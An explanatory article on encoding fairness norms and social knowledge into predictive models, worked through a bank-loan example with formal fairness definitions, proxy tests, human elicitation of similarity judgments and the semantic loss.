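# Building explicit social norms and knowledge into predictive models

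## Why a model trained on past data needs its norms stated separately

A predictive model is a computer system that learns from examples to assign a score, a label or a decision to new cases. Banks use such models to screen loan applicants, employers to sort résumés, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The examples show what people did in the past, which may differ from what a society thinks they should have done. Researchers have therefore developed methods for stating requirements separately from the data and making the model satisfy them. They can state a requirement as a logical rule, a numerical limit, a restriction on the model's structure, a set of causal assumptions or a paragraph of plain English.

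Some of these statements are norms and some are social knowledge. A *norm* states what ought to hold, for example that lenders should treat equally reliable applicants alike. *Social knowledge* is a factual claim about society that is relevant to the data, for example that loan officers under-rated applicants from a certain district.

### How a classifier copies its examples

A classifier is a predictive model that sorts cases into fixed categories, such as "creditworthy" and "not creditworthy". Most classifiers compute a score between 0 and 1, then apply a cut-off. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to reduce the *loss*, which measures the mismatch between the scores and the labels in past records. For yes/no labels the usual choice is the log loss, which is $-\log p$ for a case with label 1 and score $p$, and $-\log(1-p)$ for a case with label 0. Confident mistakes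 produce a large loss. For an applicant whose label is 0, a score of 0.99 gives a loss of 4.6, while a score of 0.6 gives 0.9.

Take a bank with records of 1,000 past applicants, 600 in group A and 400 in group B. The group is a protected attribute, meaning a trait such as sex or ethnicity on which a norm or law restricts unequal treatment. Loan officers recorded 420 applicants in group A and 200 in group B as creditworthy. Suppose for a moment that the model has no input except the group. Giving everyone in group A the score $p$ costs, in total,

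$$-420 \log p - 180 \log(1-p),$$

and this is smallest at $p = 420/600 = 0.70$. The same calculation gives 0.50 for group B. The minimum sits at the recorded share whether that share reflects the applicants' finances or the officers' habits, because the loss contains no term for the difference.

If the inputs also include income, debts and repayment history, the same reasoning applies within each set of applicants who look alike on paper. A model flexible enough to match every record, here called the copying model, achieves the lowest possible loss. It approves exactly the people the officers marked creditworthy, who make up 70% of group A and 50% of group B, a ratio of 0.71.

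In the *Introduction* to their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that people want a model to learn that smoking is associated with cancer, but may not want it to learn that girls like pink. A learning algorithm has no general way to tell these patterns apart, because the difference lies in social norms and moral judgments, not in the statistics. They illustrate the problem with machine translation. Turkish pronouns have no gender, so a system translating from Turkish into English has to choose "he" or "she" for each occupation. Labour statistics and the habit of writing "he" when the gender is unknown together predict the choice almost perfectly.

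Deleting the protected attribute does not solve the problem, because other features can stand in for it, as neighbourhood does for race in US cities (Ntoutsi, Fafalios and colleagues, *Bias in Data-driven AI Systems*, 2020). Deleting those features too would often remove relevant information. For example, the age at which a job applicant began programming correlates with gender, but it also indicates how much experience they have.

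An early case of such copying involved no machine learning. A member of staff at St George's Hospital Medical School in London wrote a program for the first screening of applicants and modified it until, by 1979, its results correlated 90–95% with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial reprinted by the AI Incident Database, reports that women and applicants from racial minorities had a reduced chance of an interview regardless of academic considerations. As many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of sex or racial origin. The application form had no question about race, so the program's input on race was deduced from surname and place of birth. The program's author tuned it to agree with past decisions, which is also the target when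 a model is trained on them.

This does not make statistical models worse than human judgment in general. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan cite a 2002 study of mortgage lending in which automated underwriting was more accurate than human judgment and produced smaller racial disparities. But much depends on what the label records. They note that lenders constructed the category of "creditworthiness" for their own purposes, and that it is not an intrinsic property of people. In the loan example, the label is an officer's opinion, so the model's accuracy measures how often it agrees with the officers.

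### What evidence can do to a fact and cannot do to a norm

A practical way to tell social knowledge from a norm is to ask what would count against it. If the bank suspects that officers under-rated group B, it can trace applicants whom the officers marked down but who borrowed elsewhere, and see how many repaid. The result may confirm or refute the suspicion. If the suspicion is right, the 200 is too low, a problem known as label bias. The statement that approval rates should not differ between groups is a norm. The ratio of 0.71 violates it but does not refute it, and a ratio of 1.00 would not have proved it. People argue for and against such a statement on grounds of fairness, law and consequences, and although facts matter in those arguments, data on past decisions cannot settle them.

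Younger defendants are statistically more likely to reoffend, but Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan observe that judges are reluctant to give them longer sentences for that reason, because they regard the young as less culpable. A model that predicts reoffending will use age if it is available, unless someone explicitly builds in the norm against doing so.

One possible way round the problem is to collect facts and apply the norm afterwards as an if-then rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Judging facts, judging norms* with four invented codes, each prohibiting three features: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. For each code, 20 people labelled each of 2,000 images or text snippets in each of two conditions. In the factual condition, people ticked which features were present without seeing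 the rule, and the researchers recorded a verdict of "violation" for anyone who ticked at least one. In the normative condition, people read the rule and judged directly whether the item broke it. An item's score in each condition was the share of its 20 labellers whose verdict was "violation".

Factual labels produced more violations than normative ones. The average gap was below 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. Telling the factual labellers the context, for instance that the clothes were for an office or school, did not remove the difference. Classifiers trained on the factual labels also found violations more often than people did in all four settings. The codes were fictional and the labellers were online workers, so the size of the gap may not carry over to loan officers or judges. Still, factual labels are a poor substitute for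 normative ones, and a written rule that a machine applies mechanically may be harsher than the same rule applied by people.

### Three norms for the loan example

Norms differ in what you have to examine to check them, and this determines which methods can enforce them. Here are three norms for the bank.

- **Equal rates.** Approval rates should not differ by group: $P(\text{approve} \mid A) = P(\text{approve} \mid B)$. This is a norm about *group rates*, and no single decision can break it. Checking it takes the whole list of decisions, and the copying model misses it by 20 percentage points.
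- **Review.** No refusal without human review: for every applicant $x$, $\text{Refused}(x) \Rightarrow \text{Reviewed}(x)$. This is a norm about a *single case*. The copying model refuses 180 people in group A and 200 in group B, so a bank that acted on its output automatically would break the norm 380 times.
- **Repayment.** A better repayment record never lowers the score, other things equal: if $x$ and $x'$ match in everything except that $x'$ has the better record, then $s(x') \ge s(x)$, where $s$ is the score. This is a norm about a *comparison*. Real applicants who match so exactly are rare, so a tester has to make up pairs and run both through the model.

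The review norm resembles Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, which restricts automated decisions and gives people a right to obtain human intervention. Ntoutsi and colleagues call the article's effectiveness uncertain. The review norm is also the clearest example of a norm this classifier could not learn from any amount of data, because human review is part of the bank's procedure and the records have no column for whether a person looked at a refusal.

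The repayment norm is harder to classify, because the same sentence can serve as social knowledge. In *Monotonicity Hints*, Sill and Abu-Mostafa (1996) used it that way when they trained small neural networks to predict default from 666 credit card applications with six numerical features. They added the assumption that better finances always mean less risk. During training they generated artificial pairs of applicants who differed in one feature. If the network scored a pair in the wrong order, the penalty was the square of the difference between the two scores; otherwise it was zero. Training maximised the network's fit to the data minus 5,000 times the average penalty.

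Averaged over 200 random splits of the data, the network's error on unseen applicants was 21.8% with the added assumption. Without it, the same network's error was 24.6%, or 23.4% when the researchers stopped training early to prevent overfitting. The gain is modest but statistically clear. However, the assumption was not purely outside knowledge. The meaning of the features was confidential, so Sill and Abu-Mostafa could not know which direction counted as "better". They fitted a linear model to the training data and took the directions from its weights.

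They justified the assumption because it lowered the error, and warned that it could hurt where the true relationship runs the other way. Past records sometimes do show the opposite relationship. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe an early medical model that learned that asthma lowers the risk of pneumonia, probably because asthmatic patients were more likely to receive in-patient care. A loan model could similarly learn that one missed payment lowers the risk of default if officers had closely supervised borrowers who missed one. A bank that holds the repayment rule as knowledge should then investigate and perhaps drop it, while a bank that holds it as a norm keeps it, accepts any loss of accuracy, and tells applicants that paying on time will never count against them.

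The experiment also illustrates a *soft constraint*, which is a requirement that the model is penalized for violating but can still violate. On pairs that the network had not trained on, the average penalty fell from 0.0051 to 0.00002, but not to zero. Sill's *Monotonic Networks* (1997) describes the method as enforcing the requirement only approximately. A *hard constraint* is a requirement that the model cannot violate on any input.

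### From hand-written rules to informed learning

Norms were easy to state explicitly in early artificial intelligence because people wrote out everything the systems used. Expert systems, which flourished in the 1970s and 1980s, stored a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. MYCIN diagnosed blood infections with about 450 of them, and in 1988 American Express fully deployed the Authorizer's Assistant to help staff approve card transactions. The same technique suited legislation. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) treated a statute on citizenship as a set of logical definitions. COHUBICOL (2022), a research project on law and computing, describes the result as a proof of concept that formalised parts of the Act in the programming language Prolog.

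In a rule-based program, a norm is a line that someone can read, dispute and amend. But these programs failed on cases their developers had not foreseen, and they took a lot of work, because experts' knowledge was hard to extract and large rule bases were hard to maintain. Learning from data removed much of that work, but the resulting models no longer contain norms written out for people to read.

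Attempts to combine learning from data with explicit knowledge are older than the current interest in fairness. *Informed Machine Learning* (von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues, 2019) traces them to weather forecasting, which has combined physical models with measurements since the 1950s. In the 1990s, researchers built neural networks from rules, with a neuron for each element of a rule, and then refined the connections through training. The survey calls this work *informed machine learning*, which means learning from data together with prior knowledge that exists separately from the data and is explicitly added to the learning process. It sorts the methods by where the knowledge comes from, how it is written down (as equations, logic rules, graphs, probabilities and so on), and where it enters the learning process.

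Norms fit the second and third questions well but the first one badly. von Rueden and colleagues define knowledge as validated information, and they list its sources as natural science, social science, expert knowledge and world knowledge. A rule that people tend to trust those whom their trusted contacts trust fits this definition, since researchers could check it with a questionnaire. "Approval rates should not differ by group" does not fit, because no experiment can validate it. Their survey mentions regulatory guidelines among the constraints that a purely data-driven model might miss, but it doesn't say who would have the authority to issue them, which is the question that replaces validation for norms.

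The explicit call to build norms into models came from research on discrimination. Ntoutsi and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, social scientists and lawyers, argued in 2020 that it was necessary to move beyond algorithms optimised for predictive performance and to "embed ethical and legal principles in their design, training and deployment". They added that technical measures alone would not be enough and that society has to supply acceptable definitions of fairness. Later work also uses social knowledge. In *ProbLog4Fairness*, Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025) note that definitions of fairness can be incompatible even when each is desirable, and suggest that it may be easier to describe how the data became biased and correct for that during training.

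### Where a norm can enter

The mathematics of informed learning carries over to norms without change. von Rueden and colleagues write the general training problem as

$$f^* = \arg\min_f \Big( \lambda_l \sum_i L(f(x_i), y_i) + \lambda_r R(f) + \lambda_k L_k(f(x_i), x_i) \Big).$$

$L$ is the ordinary loss on the labels $y_i$, $R$ penalises needless complexity, and $L_k$ measures how far the model $f$ violates the added requirement. The $\lambda$s set the weight of each part. Because $L_k$ contains no labels, a norm expressed this way does not depend on the officers' opinions, and one can apply it to people whom no officer rated.

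The survey identifies four ways to build norms and knowledge into a model, one of which is adding a term to the loss. Language models allow a fifth, which is giving the model instructions in text.

| Entry point | What changes | Example for the bank | Can the model still violate the norm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The labels, or the weight of each record | Relabel 80 applicants in group B as creditworthy, which brings both groups to 70% | Yes; the edited records influence the model but do not bind it |
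| Loss | A penalty term joins the objective | Penalise artificial pairs in which the better repayment record gets the lower score | Yes, at a price that $\lambda_k$ fixes |
| Model structure | The set of functions that the model can express | Allow only functions that never fall as the repayment record improves | No |
| Output | Scores or decisions after training | Hold each refusal until a person has reviewed it | No, provided every refusal passes through the check |
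| Instructions in text | The written guidance that a language model receives | State the repayment norm in the instructions | Yes, and no formula limits how often |

The choice depends partly on the type of norm. A gate at the output guarantees the review norm without retraining. The equal-rates norm is harder to guarantee because it concerns a population, and a model that approves both groups equally often among the 1,000 past applicants may not do so among the next 1,000. A guarantee can also be too rigid. *Knowledge Integration in Differentiable Models* (2026) compares purely data-driven, soft-constrained and hard-constrained models of an electrical generator. The hard-constrained version builds in the exact physical equations, so every model that training can produce obeys them. That is attractive when the equations are true of every generator, but a norm built in as firmly will also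 hold in cases where its supporters would have made an exception.

Text requires little formal work compared with the other entry points. von Rueden and colleagues observed that the more formally someone represents knowledge, the more easily it enters the learning process. This is still true for most methods, because someone must turn "a better repayment record" into a variable and an inequality. Language models can do some of that translation. In *Sample-Efficient Behavior Cloning Using General Domain Knowledge* (2025), a language model turns advice in ordinary language into code that structures the model being trained. A bank can also give a language model the norm directly when the model assesses an applicant. The bank then has no inequality to verify, so it must test whether the sentence changed the decisions.

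## Turning a norm into a formula

To check a norm automatically, a bank needs an expression that a computer can evaluate on a list of applicants and decisions. Before "lenders should treat equally reliable applicants alike" can become an equation or an inequality, someone has to decide whom it covers, which outcome counts as favourable, which groups to compare, what makes two applicants similar and how much deviation to tolerate. Each of these choices involves a value judgment, although it often looks like routine data preparation.

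### The choices inside one sentence

The bank's records cover 1,000 applicants but omit anyone whom a branch employee talked out of applying, so no formula over these records can measure how the bank treated those people. Whom the formula compares matters as much. Shah (2026) points out in *Elicited Adaptation* that if a rule compares people only with others in their own community, a model can satisfy the rule while giving everyone in one community a score of 0 and everyone in another a score of 1.

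A formula that counts loan approvals as the favourable outcome treats a loan on bad terms the same as one on good terms. It would therefore miss steering, which means guiding members of minorities towards less advantageous credit. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) discusses this concern in the case of a credit card company that used web-tracking data to decide which cards to show first-time visitors.

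Even if the law names the protected attribute, whoever prepares the data decides how to group people by it. Kestel and Kern (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Architectures for Algorithmic Fairness*, trained a model on US survey data to predict who has public health insurance. They put people recorded as white or Asian in one group, because both had above-average coverage, and everyone else in the other. Comparing these two groups cannot reveal a gap between minorities in the same group. Lenders rarely even observe race directly and usually estimate it, for instance from surnames and addresses, as Sharma (2026) notes in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*.

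The bank has to turn "reliable" into a column in the data, for which it could use the officers' marks or actual repayment. It also has to decide how large a difference in approval rates to allow. If it approves 420 of 600 applicants in group A, exact equality requires it to approve 280 of 400 in group B, and 279 would break the rule.

Dwork and colleagues expected that a regulator would typically impose the standard of similarity, or that a civil rights organisation would propose one. But in US lending, where testing for discrimination is decades old, firms vary widely in how they test, even though regulators' examinations drive the compliance work, according to *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a study based on 35 interviews. Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, cites practitioners' complaint that regulators offer no concrete metrics. Lenders' own staff therefore devise much of the formula.

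### Norms about groups

$\hat Y = 1$ means the bank approves an applicant, and $Y = 1$ means the applicant is reliable according to whichever record the bank chooses. Three definitions compare groups.

- *Demographic parity* is the equal-rates norm: $P(\hat Y{=}1 \mid A) = P(\hat Y{=}1 \mid B)$.
- *Equalised odds* compares people whose true outcome is the same: $P(\hat Y{=}1 \mid Y{=}y, A) = P(\hat Y{=}1 \mid Y{=}y, B)$ for both $y=1$ and $y=0$. The first case is the true positive rate, the share of reliable applicants whom the bank approves. The second is the false positive rate, the share of unreliable applicants whom it approves.
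- *Predictive parity* compares people whom the bank approved. An approval is correct equally often in each group: $P(Y{=}1 \mid \hat Y{=}1, A) = P(Y{=}1 \mid \hat Y{=}1, B)$.

Suppose the bank finds that 80 of the 200 people officers marked down in group B would have repaid, while all the marks in group A were correct. The table compares the copying model with a wider model that also approves those 80. Each cell gives group A first, then group B.

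| Model, and record of reliability | Approval rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Approvals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying model, officers' marks | 70% / 50% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| Copying model, repayment | 70% / 50% | 100% / 71% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| Wider model, officers' marks | 70% / 70% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 40% | 100% / 71% |
| Wider model, repayment | 70% / 70% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |

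The copying model satisfies equalised odds and predictive parity perfectly when judged against the officers' marks, because it agrees with the officers about everyone. When judged against repayment, it turns away 80 of the 280 reliable applicants in group B and fails equalised odds. The wider model has no faults when judged against repayment, but it fails both definitions when judged against the officers' marks. The decisions are identical in each pair of rows, so the results differ only because of the choice of record.

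Demographic parity needs no record of reliability, so it avoids label bias, but a bank can satisfy it while choosing applicants badly. The bank could approve all 120 unreliable applicants in group B and only 160 of the 280 reliable ones, and the approval rates would still match. Dwork and colleagues warn that a firm might do this deliberately. The resulting defaults would then seem to justify refusing the group in future.

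A well-known dispute about COMPAS, a tool that scores US defendants on their risk of reoffending, set equalised odds against predictive parity. As *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts, the news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were labelled high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not. The developer replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate in both groups. ProPublica had grouped defendants by what they later did, whereas the developer had grouped them by what the tool predicted. Proofs have since shown that the two standards generally conflict when base rates differ.

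### Norms about individuals

*Individual fairness* is the requirement that similar people receive similar treatment. Dwork and colleagues turned it into what mathematicians call a Lipschitz condition, a limit on how fast an output can change as the input changes:

$$D\big(M(x), M(x')\big) \le k \cdot d(x, x').$$

Here $d$ measures how different two applicants are for the purpose at hand, $M(x)$ gives applicant $x$'s chances of each outcome, $D$ measures how different two applicants' chances are, and $k$ sets how large a difference in chances is allowed per unit of distance between applicants. Suppose two applicants are at distance 0.1 and their chances of approval are 0.62 and 0.48. The gap of 0.14 exceeds the limit of 0.1 when $k=1$ but is within the limit of 0.2 when $k=2$. Dwork and colleagues leave out $k$ because rescaling $d$ has the same effect.

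The condition applies to people's chances of each outcome, so an ordinary cut-off can violate it. If two similar applicants score 0.52 and 0.48 and the cut-off is 0.5, the first is certain to get a loan and the second is certain to be refused. Dwork and colleagues therefore let the classifier randomise, which would give the first applicant a 52% chance of a loan and the second a 48% chance. A bank that won't randomise its decisions can apply the condition only to its scores, which gives applicants a much weaker guarantee.

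*Counterfactual fairness* requires a model to give an applicant the same prediction it would have given had their protected attribute been different, under a stated causal model. This is written $f(x) = f(cf(x))$, where $f$ is the model's prediction, $x$ is the applicant and $cf(x)$ is the counterfactual version of the applicant. Suppose an applicant in group B lives in district 5 and scores 0.46. If group has no effect on where people live in the causal model, her counterfactual has the same address and, provided nothing else changes, a predictive model that ignores group also scores it 0.46. If the causal model instead places her counterfactual in district 2, where the score would be 0.58, the same prediction is unfair under this definition. The bank therefore has to assume how group affects where people live, and the formula can't test that assumption.

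The repayment norm takes the form of *monotonicity*, which specifies only the order of applicants' scores, not the distance between them. A model breaks the norm if it gives a score of 0.55 to an applicant with two missed payments and 0.51 to an otherwise identical applicant with one.

### The same norms as logical axioms

Kestel and Kern write many of these definitions in first-order logic, a formal language built from expressions such as "for all", "there exists" and "if … then". For a case $x$, $y(x)$ is the recorded outcome, $a(x)$ the protected attribute and $cf(x)$ the counterfactual. The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of", and they define $u \perp v$ to hold when $u$ occurs in the same proportion for every value of $v$. In the table, $f$ stands for their prediction function, to avoid confusion with probability.

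| Norm | Axiom |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | $\forall x:\ f(x) \perp a(x)$ |
| Equalised odds | $\forall x, y:\ y(x)=y \Rightarrow f(x) \perp a(x)$ |
| Predictive parity | $\forall x:\ f(x)=1 \Rightarrow y(x) \perp a(x)$ |
| Counterfactual fairness | $\forall x:\ f(x) = f(cf(x))$ |
| Individual fairness | $\forall x_1, x_2:\ d_Y(f(x_1), f(x_2)) \le k \cdot d_X(x_1, x_2)$ |
| Monotonicity | $\forall x_1, x_2:\ o(x_1)=o(x_2) \wedge r(x_1) \le r(x_2) \Rightarrow f(x_1) \le f(x_2)$ |

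Three rows differ from their list. Their version of predictive parity also covers refusals, which matters because 40% of the people the copying model refuses in group B are reliable according to the repayment record, compared with none in group A. They give no monotonicity axiom, so the last row adds two functions, $r$ for the repayment record and $o$ for everything else about the applicant.

The remaining change corrects an error in Kestel and Kern, who print the individual fairness condition with the two distances swapped, as $d_X(x_1,x_2) \le k \cdot d_Y(f(x_1),f(x_2))$, in all three places where it appears. If two applicants have identical finances but scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the left side is 0, so the printed axiom holds even though the norm forbids this treatment. If everyone gets the same score, the right side is 0, so the printed axiom fails as soon as any two applicants differ, whereas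 Dwork and colleagues observe that treating everyone identically always satisfies their condition. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) gives the distances in the right order.

Kestel and Kern also begin the axiom with "there exists a $k$". Even with the distances corrected, the axiom would then rule out almost no models, because in any finite list where no two applicants are at distance zero, a large enough $k$ satisfies it whatever the model does. Someone has to fix $k$ in advance, which again means choosing a tolerance.

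The first three axioms describe the whole list of applicants, even though they are written in terms of each applicant $x$, because checking independence ($\perp$) requires counting across the list. The axioms have no symbols for obligation or exceptions, which require other logics. Training a network on the axioms usually means replacing true and false with degrees of truth.

### Why deleting the attribute does not express the norm

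A simpler formalisation is to remove the protected attribute from the inputs. This approach has roots in US law, which distinguishes disparate treatment, where a decision uses a protected attribute or a stand-in for it, from disparate impact, where a neutral-looking process produces unequal outcomes. Sharma explains that lenders typically guard against disparate treatment by building models without the attribute.

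But deleting the group column restricts only the model's inputs, so it doesn't guarantee that the outputs satisfy the norms above. If the remaining columns can distinguish the applicants whom the officers marked differently, the copying model makes the same 1,000 decisions, and approval rates stay at 70% and 50%. Single features such as neighbourhood, or combinations of features such as a person's browsing history, can stand in for the missing column, according to *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025). Deletion also makes the problem harder to see, because the bank needs to know or estimate people's groups to calculate any group rate.

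One could extend the ban to every proxy, meaning every feature that reveals the group. That requires a threshold. Sharma's test looks for the range of a feature's values in which members of a group are most concentrated, and flags the feature if their share there reaches

$$T = \frac{B\pi}{1 - \pi + B\pi},$$

where $\pi$ is the group's share of all applicants and $B$ is the strength of evidence that the tester demands. A fixed threshold would treat groups unequally. To reach a share of 95%, a group that makes up half the population needs evidence of strength 19, while one that makes up 3% needs about 614.

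In the loan example, $\pi$ is 0.4 for group B. Suppose 90 of 100 applicants from a postcode belong to the group. The bank flags the postcode if $B=10$, which sets the threshold at 87%, but not if $B=20$, which raises it to 93%. Sharma lets the practitioner choose $B$ to reflect "the organization's position and its domain expertise", and suggests calibrating it against features such as credit scores, which the industry has agreed to accept even though they differ between groups. This makes the test consistent across features and groups, but it takes the industry's existing judgment of what is acceptable as given.

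Another approach keeps the attribute and tests whether changing it alone changes the decision. Kestel and Kern use this shortcut in their experiment, where $cf(x)$ only flips the protected attribute. Cooper and Bousdira (2026), in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, show how it can fail. Suppose the law allows only women to take three months of parental leave, and an employer's model denies a bonus to every woman. Testing the decision on a woman who took the leave would require comparing her with a man who also took it, but no such man can exist. The test therefore finds no evidence of unfairness in her case, even though the model uses only sex to decide.

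Cooper and Bousdira instead examine the reasons for a decision. A sufficient reason is a set of facts about a person that guarantees the decision for everyone who shares them, counting only people who could exist. "She took the leave" is sufficient here, because everyone who took it is a woman. But "she is a woman" covers the same cases and more, so they discard the narrower reason. The remaining reason includes a protected feature, so they call the decision unfair.

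This definition requires someone to write down the relevant social knowledge, such as who may take leave. It also relies on constraints that hold without exception, so it would not cover a postcode where 90% of applicants belong to group B. The method therefore complements but cannot replace a statistical test for proxies.

### Asking people who is similar

Individual fairness avoids some of these problems because its distance can ignore whatever should not matter, but someone has to specify that distance. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, wrote that this requirement had kept individual fairness from being used in practice, and proposed approximating the distance from the answers of a human arbiter who has relevant expertise and no explicit biases. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) uses an easier task, in which people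 say which individuals are equally deserving without scoring how similar they are.

*An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (2019) turns such answers into constraints. Suppose three of five panel members say that the bank should treat applicant 2 at least as well as applicant 1, but the model gives applicant 2 an approval chance of 0.5 and applicant 1 a chance of 0.8. The gap of 0.3 exceeds a tolerance of 0.1 by 0.2, and multiplying this excess by the share of the panel who agreed, 3/5, gives 0.12. Training then keeps the average of these weighted excesses below a second limit. The weights account for disagreement within the panel, and nobody has to define a distance between applicants.

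Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, tried to learn a distance between defendants from people's judgments. Twenty people in the US who said they had served on a jury rated how likely each of 200 defendants was to reoffend, on a five-point scale. Algorithms then learned distances that put similarly rated defendants close together, with 140 defendants used for training and 60 for testing. The learned distances were clearly better than plain geometric distance at comparisons such as "a is closer to b than to c", but only slightly better at predicting ratings.

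The main weakness is that the study assumes a rating of risk reveals a norm, when it is a belief about a fact. The participants' bail decisions suggest that people who rate risk the same way can hold different norms. One participant would have granted bail to 76.5% of the defendants they considered extremely likely to reoffend, while at least one other would have granted it to none of the defendants they rated that way.

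In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) showed 234 people 14 pairs of real defendants with similar criminal histories. One defendant in each pair was classified as low risk and the other as high risk, and the study asked participants directly whether the difference was fair. Some participants saw only the criminal histories, and others also saw race, age or sex. The share of "fair" answers was 54.0% with history alone, 55.9% with race, 58.5% with age and 54.2% with sex, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

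Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a similarity measure should consider age and sex but ignore race. At least for age, this conclusion rests more on legal arguments and participants' written comments than on the ratings. By the study's own logic, accepting opposite outcomes for a supposedly similar pair also counts against the similarity measure itself, and participants did so in 54.0% of answers before any demographic feature appeared.

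Shah asks separately which people are similar and how large a gap in their scores is acceptable. For each of two populations of COMPAS defendants, African-American and Caucasian, ten annotators judged 500 pairs for similarity. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.55 and 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another 60 people then gave 12,000 judgments on score gaps between similar defendants. Acceptance typically fell to half at a gap of 0.039 among Black respondents and 0.063 among white respondents, but the data do not establish a real difference between the two panels. People can evidently make both kinds of judgment, but they disagree enough that choosing a panel and a rule for combining its answers is still a value judgment.

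### What a formula can lose

A measurable stand-in can replace the concept that people had in mind. Jacobs and Wallach's *Measurement and Fairness* (2021) and Selbst and colleagues' *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019) are well-known statements of this objection. In a clear example from Shah's experiments, Shah moved all of a trained model's scores towards 0.5, shrinking the gaps between them to a tenth of their original size. Violations of the elicited tolerances fell from 22% to zero, but every defendant stayed on the same side of the 0.5 cut-off, so no decision changed.

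The objection also applies to what a formula leaves out. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) argues that each definition of fairness in the COMPAS dispute served a particular stakeholder's interests, and that the analysis might better address the broader process. The definitions in the loan example all take the price of the loan and the bank's lending policy as given.

Adding more formulas does not fully capture a norm. Smola and Smola prove that whenever the data of two groups differ, a model can satisfy any finite list of criteria and still violate another. Each criterion compares one average between the groups, and groups that match on every listed average can still differ on others. A checklist therefore cannot certify fairness. But the theorem counts every remaining difference as a potential violation, including ones that nobody would object to, so it does not identify which are unfair.

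The best defence of writing a norm as a formula is that unwritten standards have the same defects and are harder to criticise. Dwork and colleagues point out that college admissions and credit scoring already use measures of similarity, and argue that these measures should be public. Anyone can find the swapped distances in Kestel and Kern's axiom by testing it on two invented applicants, without access to a bank's data.

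Inspecting a rule still requires knowledge of the world as well as the formula. Cooper and Bousdira imagine an adoption agency that may consider whether each parent shares the child's race, but not whether the parents share a race with each other. It approves a couple if both share the child's race, or if neither does but they share a race with each other. When both share the child's race, the agency appears to approve them for the permitted reason. But two people who share the child's race also share a race with each other, and a reader who knows this can see that the rule approves every same-race couple and refuses every mixed one.

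## Adding the norm to the training loss

A neural network learns through many small changes to its weights. The training program calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure can't use a rule that is only true or false, because a slight change in the weights usually leaves the rule's value the same. For example, if the bank's model refuses an applicant without review, it breaks the review norm at a refusal score of 0.9 and still breaks it at 0.8, so the program can't detect that 0.8 is an improvement. Adding the rule to the loss requires replacing "true or false" with a number that changes smoothly, such as the probability that the rule holds or a degree of truth.

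### The probability that a rule holds

*A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) proposed the *semantic loss*, which treats each output of a network as the probability that some statement is true. Suppose the bank's network has two outputs for each applicant, one for refusing the loan and one for sending the file to a human reviewer. For one applicant, the outputs are 0.9 and 0.2. Each action is either taken or not, so there are four possible results.

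| Refused | Reviewed | Probability | Does "refusal requires review" hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | Yes |
| Yes | No | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | No |
| No | Yes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | Yes |
| No | No | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | Yes |

The rule holds with probability 0.18 + 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.28, and the semantic loss is $-\log 0.28 = 1.27$. For any rule $\alpha$ and outputs $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the formula is

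$$L^s(\alpha, s) = -\log \sum_{x \models \alpha} \ \prod_{i:\,x_i = 1} s_i \prod_{i:\,x_i = 0} (1 - s_i),$$

where the sum runs over every combination $x$ of yes and no that satisfies the rule. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus a chosen weight times this quantity.

Xu and colleagues derived the formula from a list of requirements and proved that only this formula and rescaled versions of it meet them. A stricter rule must never have a lower loss than a looser one. Outputs that already satisfy the rule must have a loss of zero. If the rule is just a label, such as "this applicant is creditworthy", the semantic loss must reduce to the ordinary log loss. These requirements imply that rewording a rule without changing its meaning leaves the loss unchanged.

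The multiplication in the table assumes that the outputs are independent, which can be misleading. For example, a network might output 0.5 for both refusal and review, but request a review in exactly the cases where it refuses. The rule would never be broken, yet the formula would still give a 25% chance of an unreviewed refusal and add a loss of 0.29.

The rule doesn't use labels, so training can apply it to unlabelled cases. Xu and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, with the rule that each image shows exactly one digit. When the network had labels for only 100 images, the rule raised its accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%, because the network also had to assign a single digit to every unlabelled image. The rule made almost no difference when the network had all the labels.

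The semantic loss also helped networks follow rules that are much harder to satisfy. In one task, a network had to find the shortest path across a 4-by-4 grid with some connections missing, and the rule required the chosen connections to form a single path between two given points. Adding the semantic loss raised the share of answers that were valid paths from 7.0% to 69.9%, though the share of individual connections the network got right fell slightly, from 85.9% to 83.1%. In another task, the network had to predict how people would rank four types of sushi, and the share of valid rankings rose from 2.7% to 55.3%. The semantic loss is clearly a soft constraint, since about 30% of the network's answers in the grid task still broke the rule.

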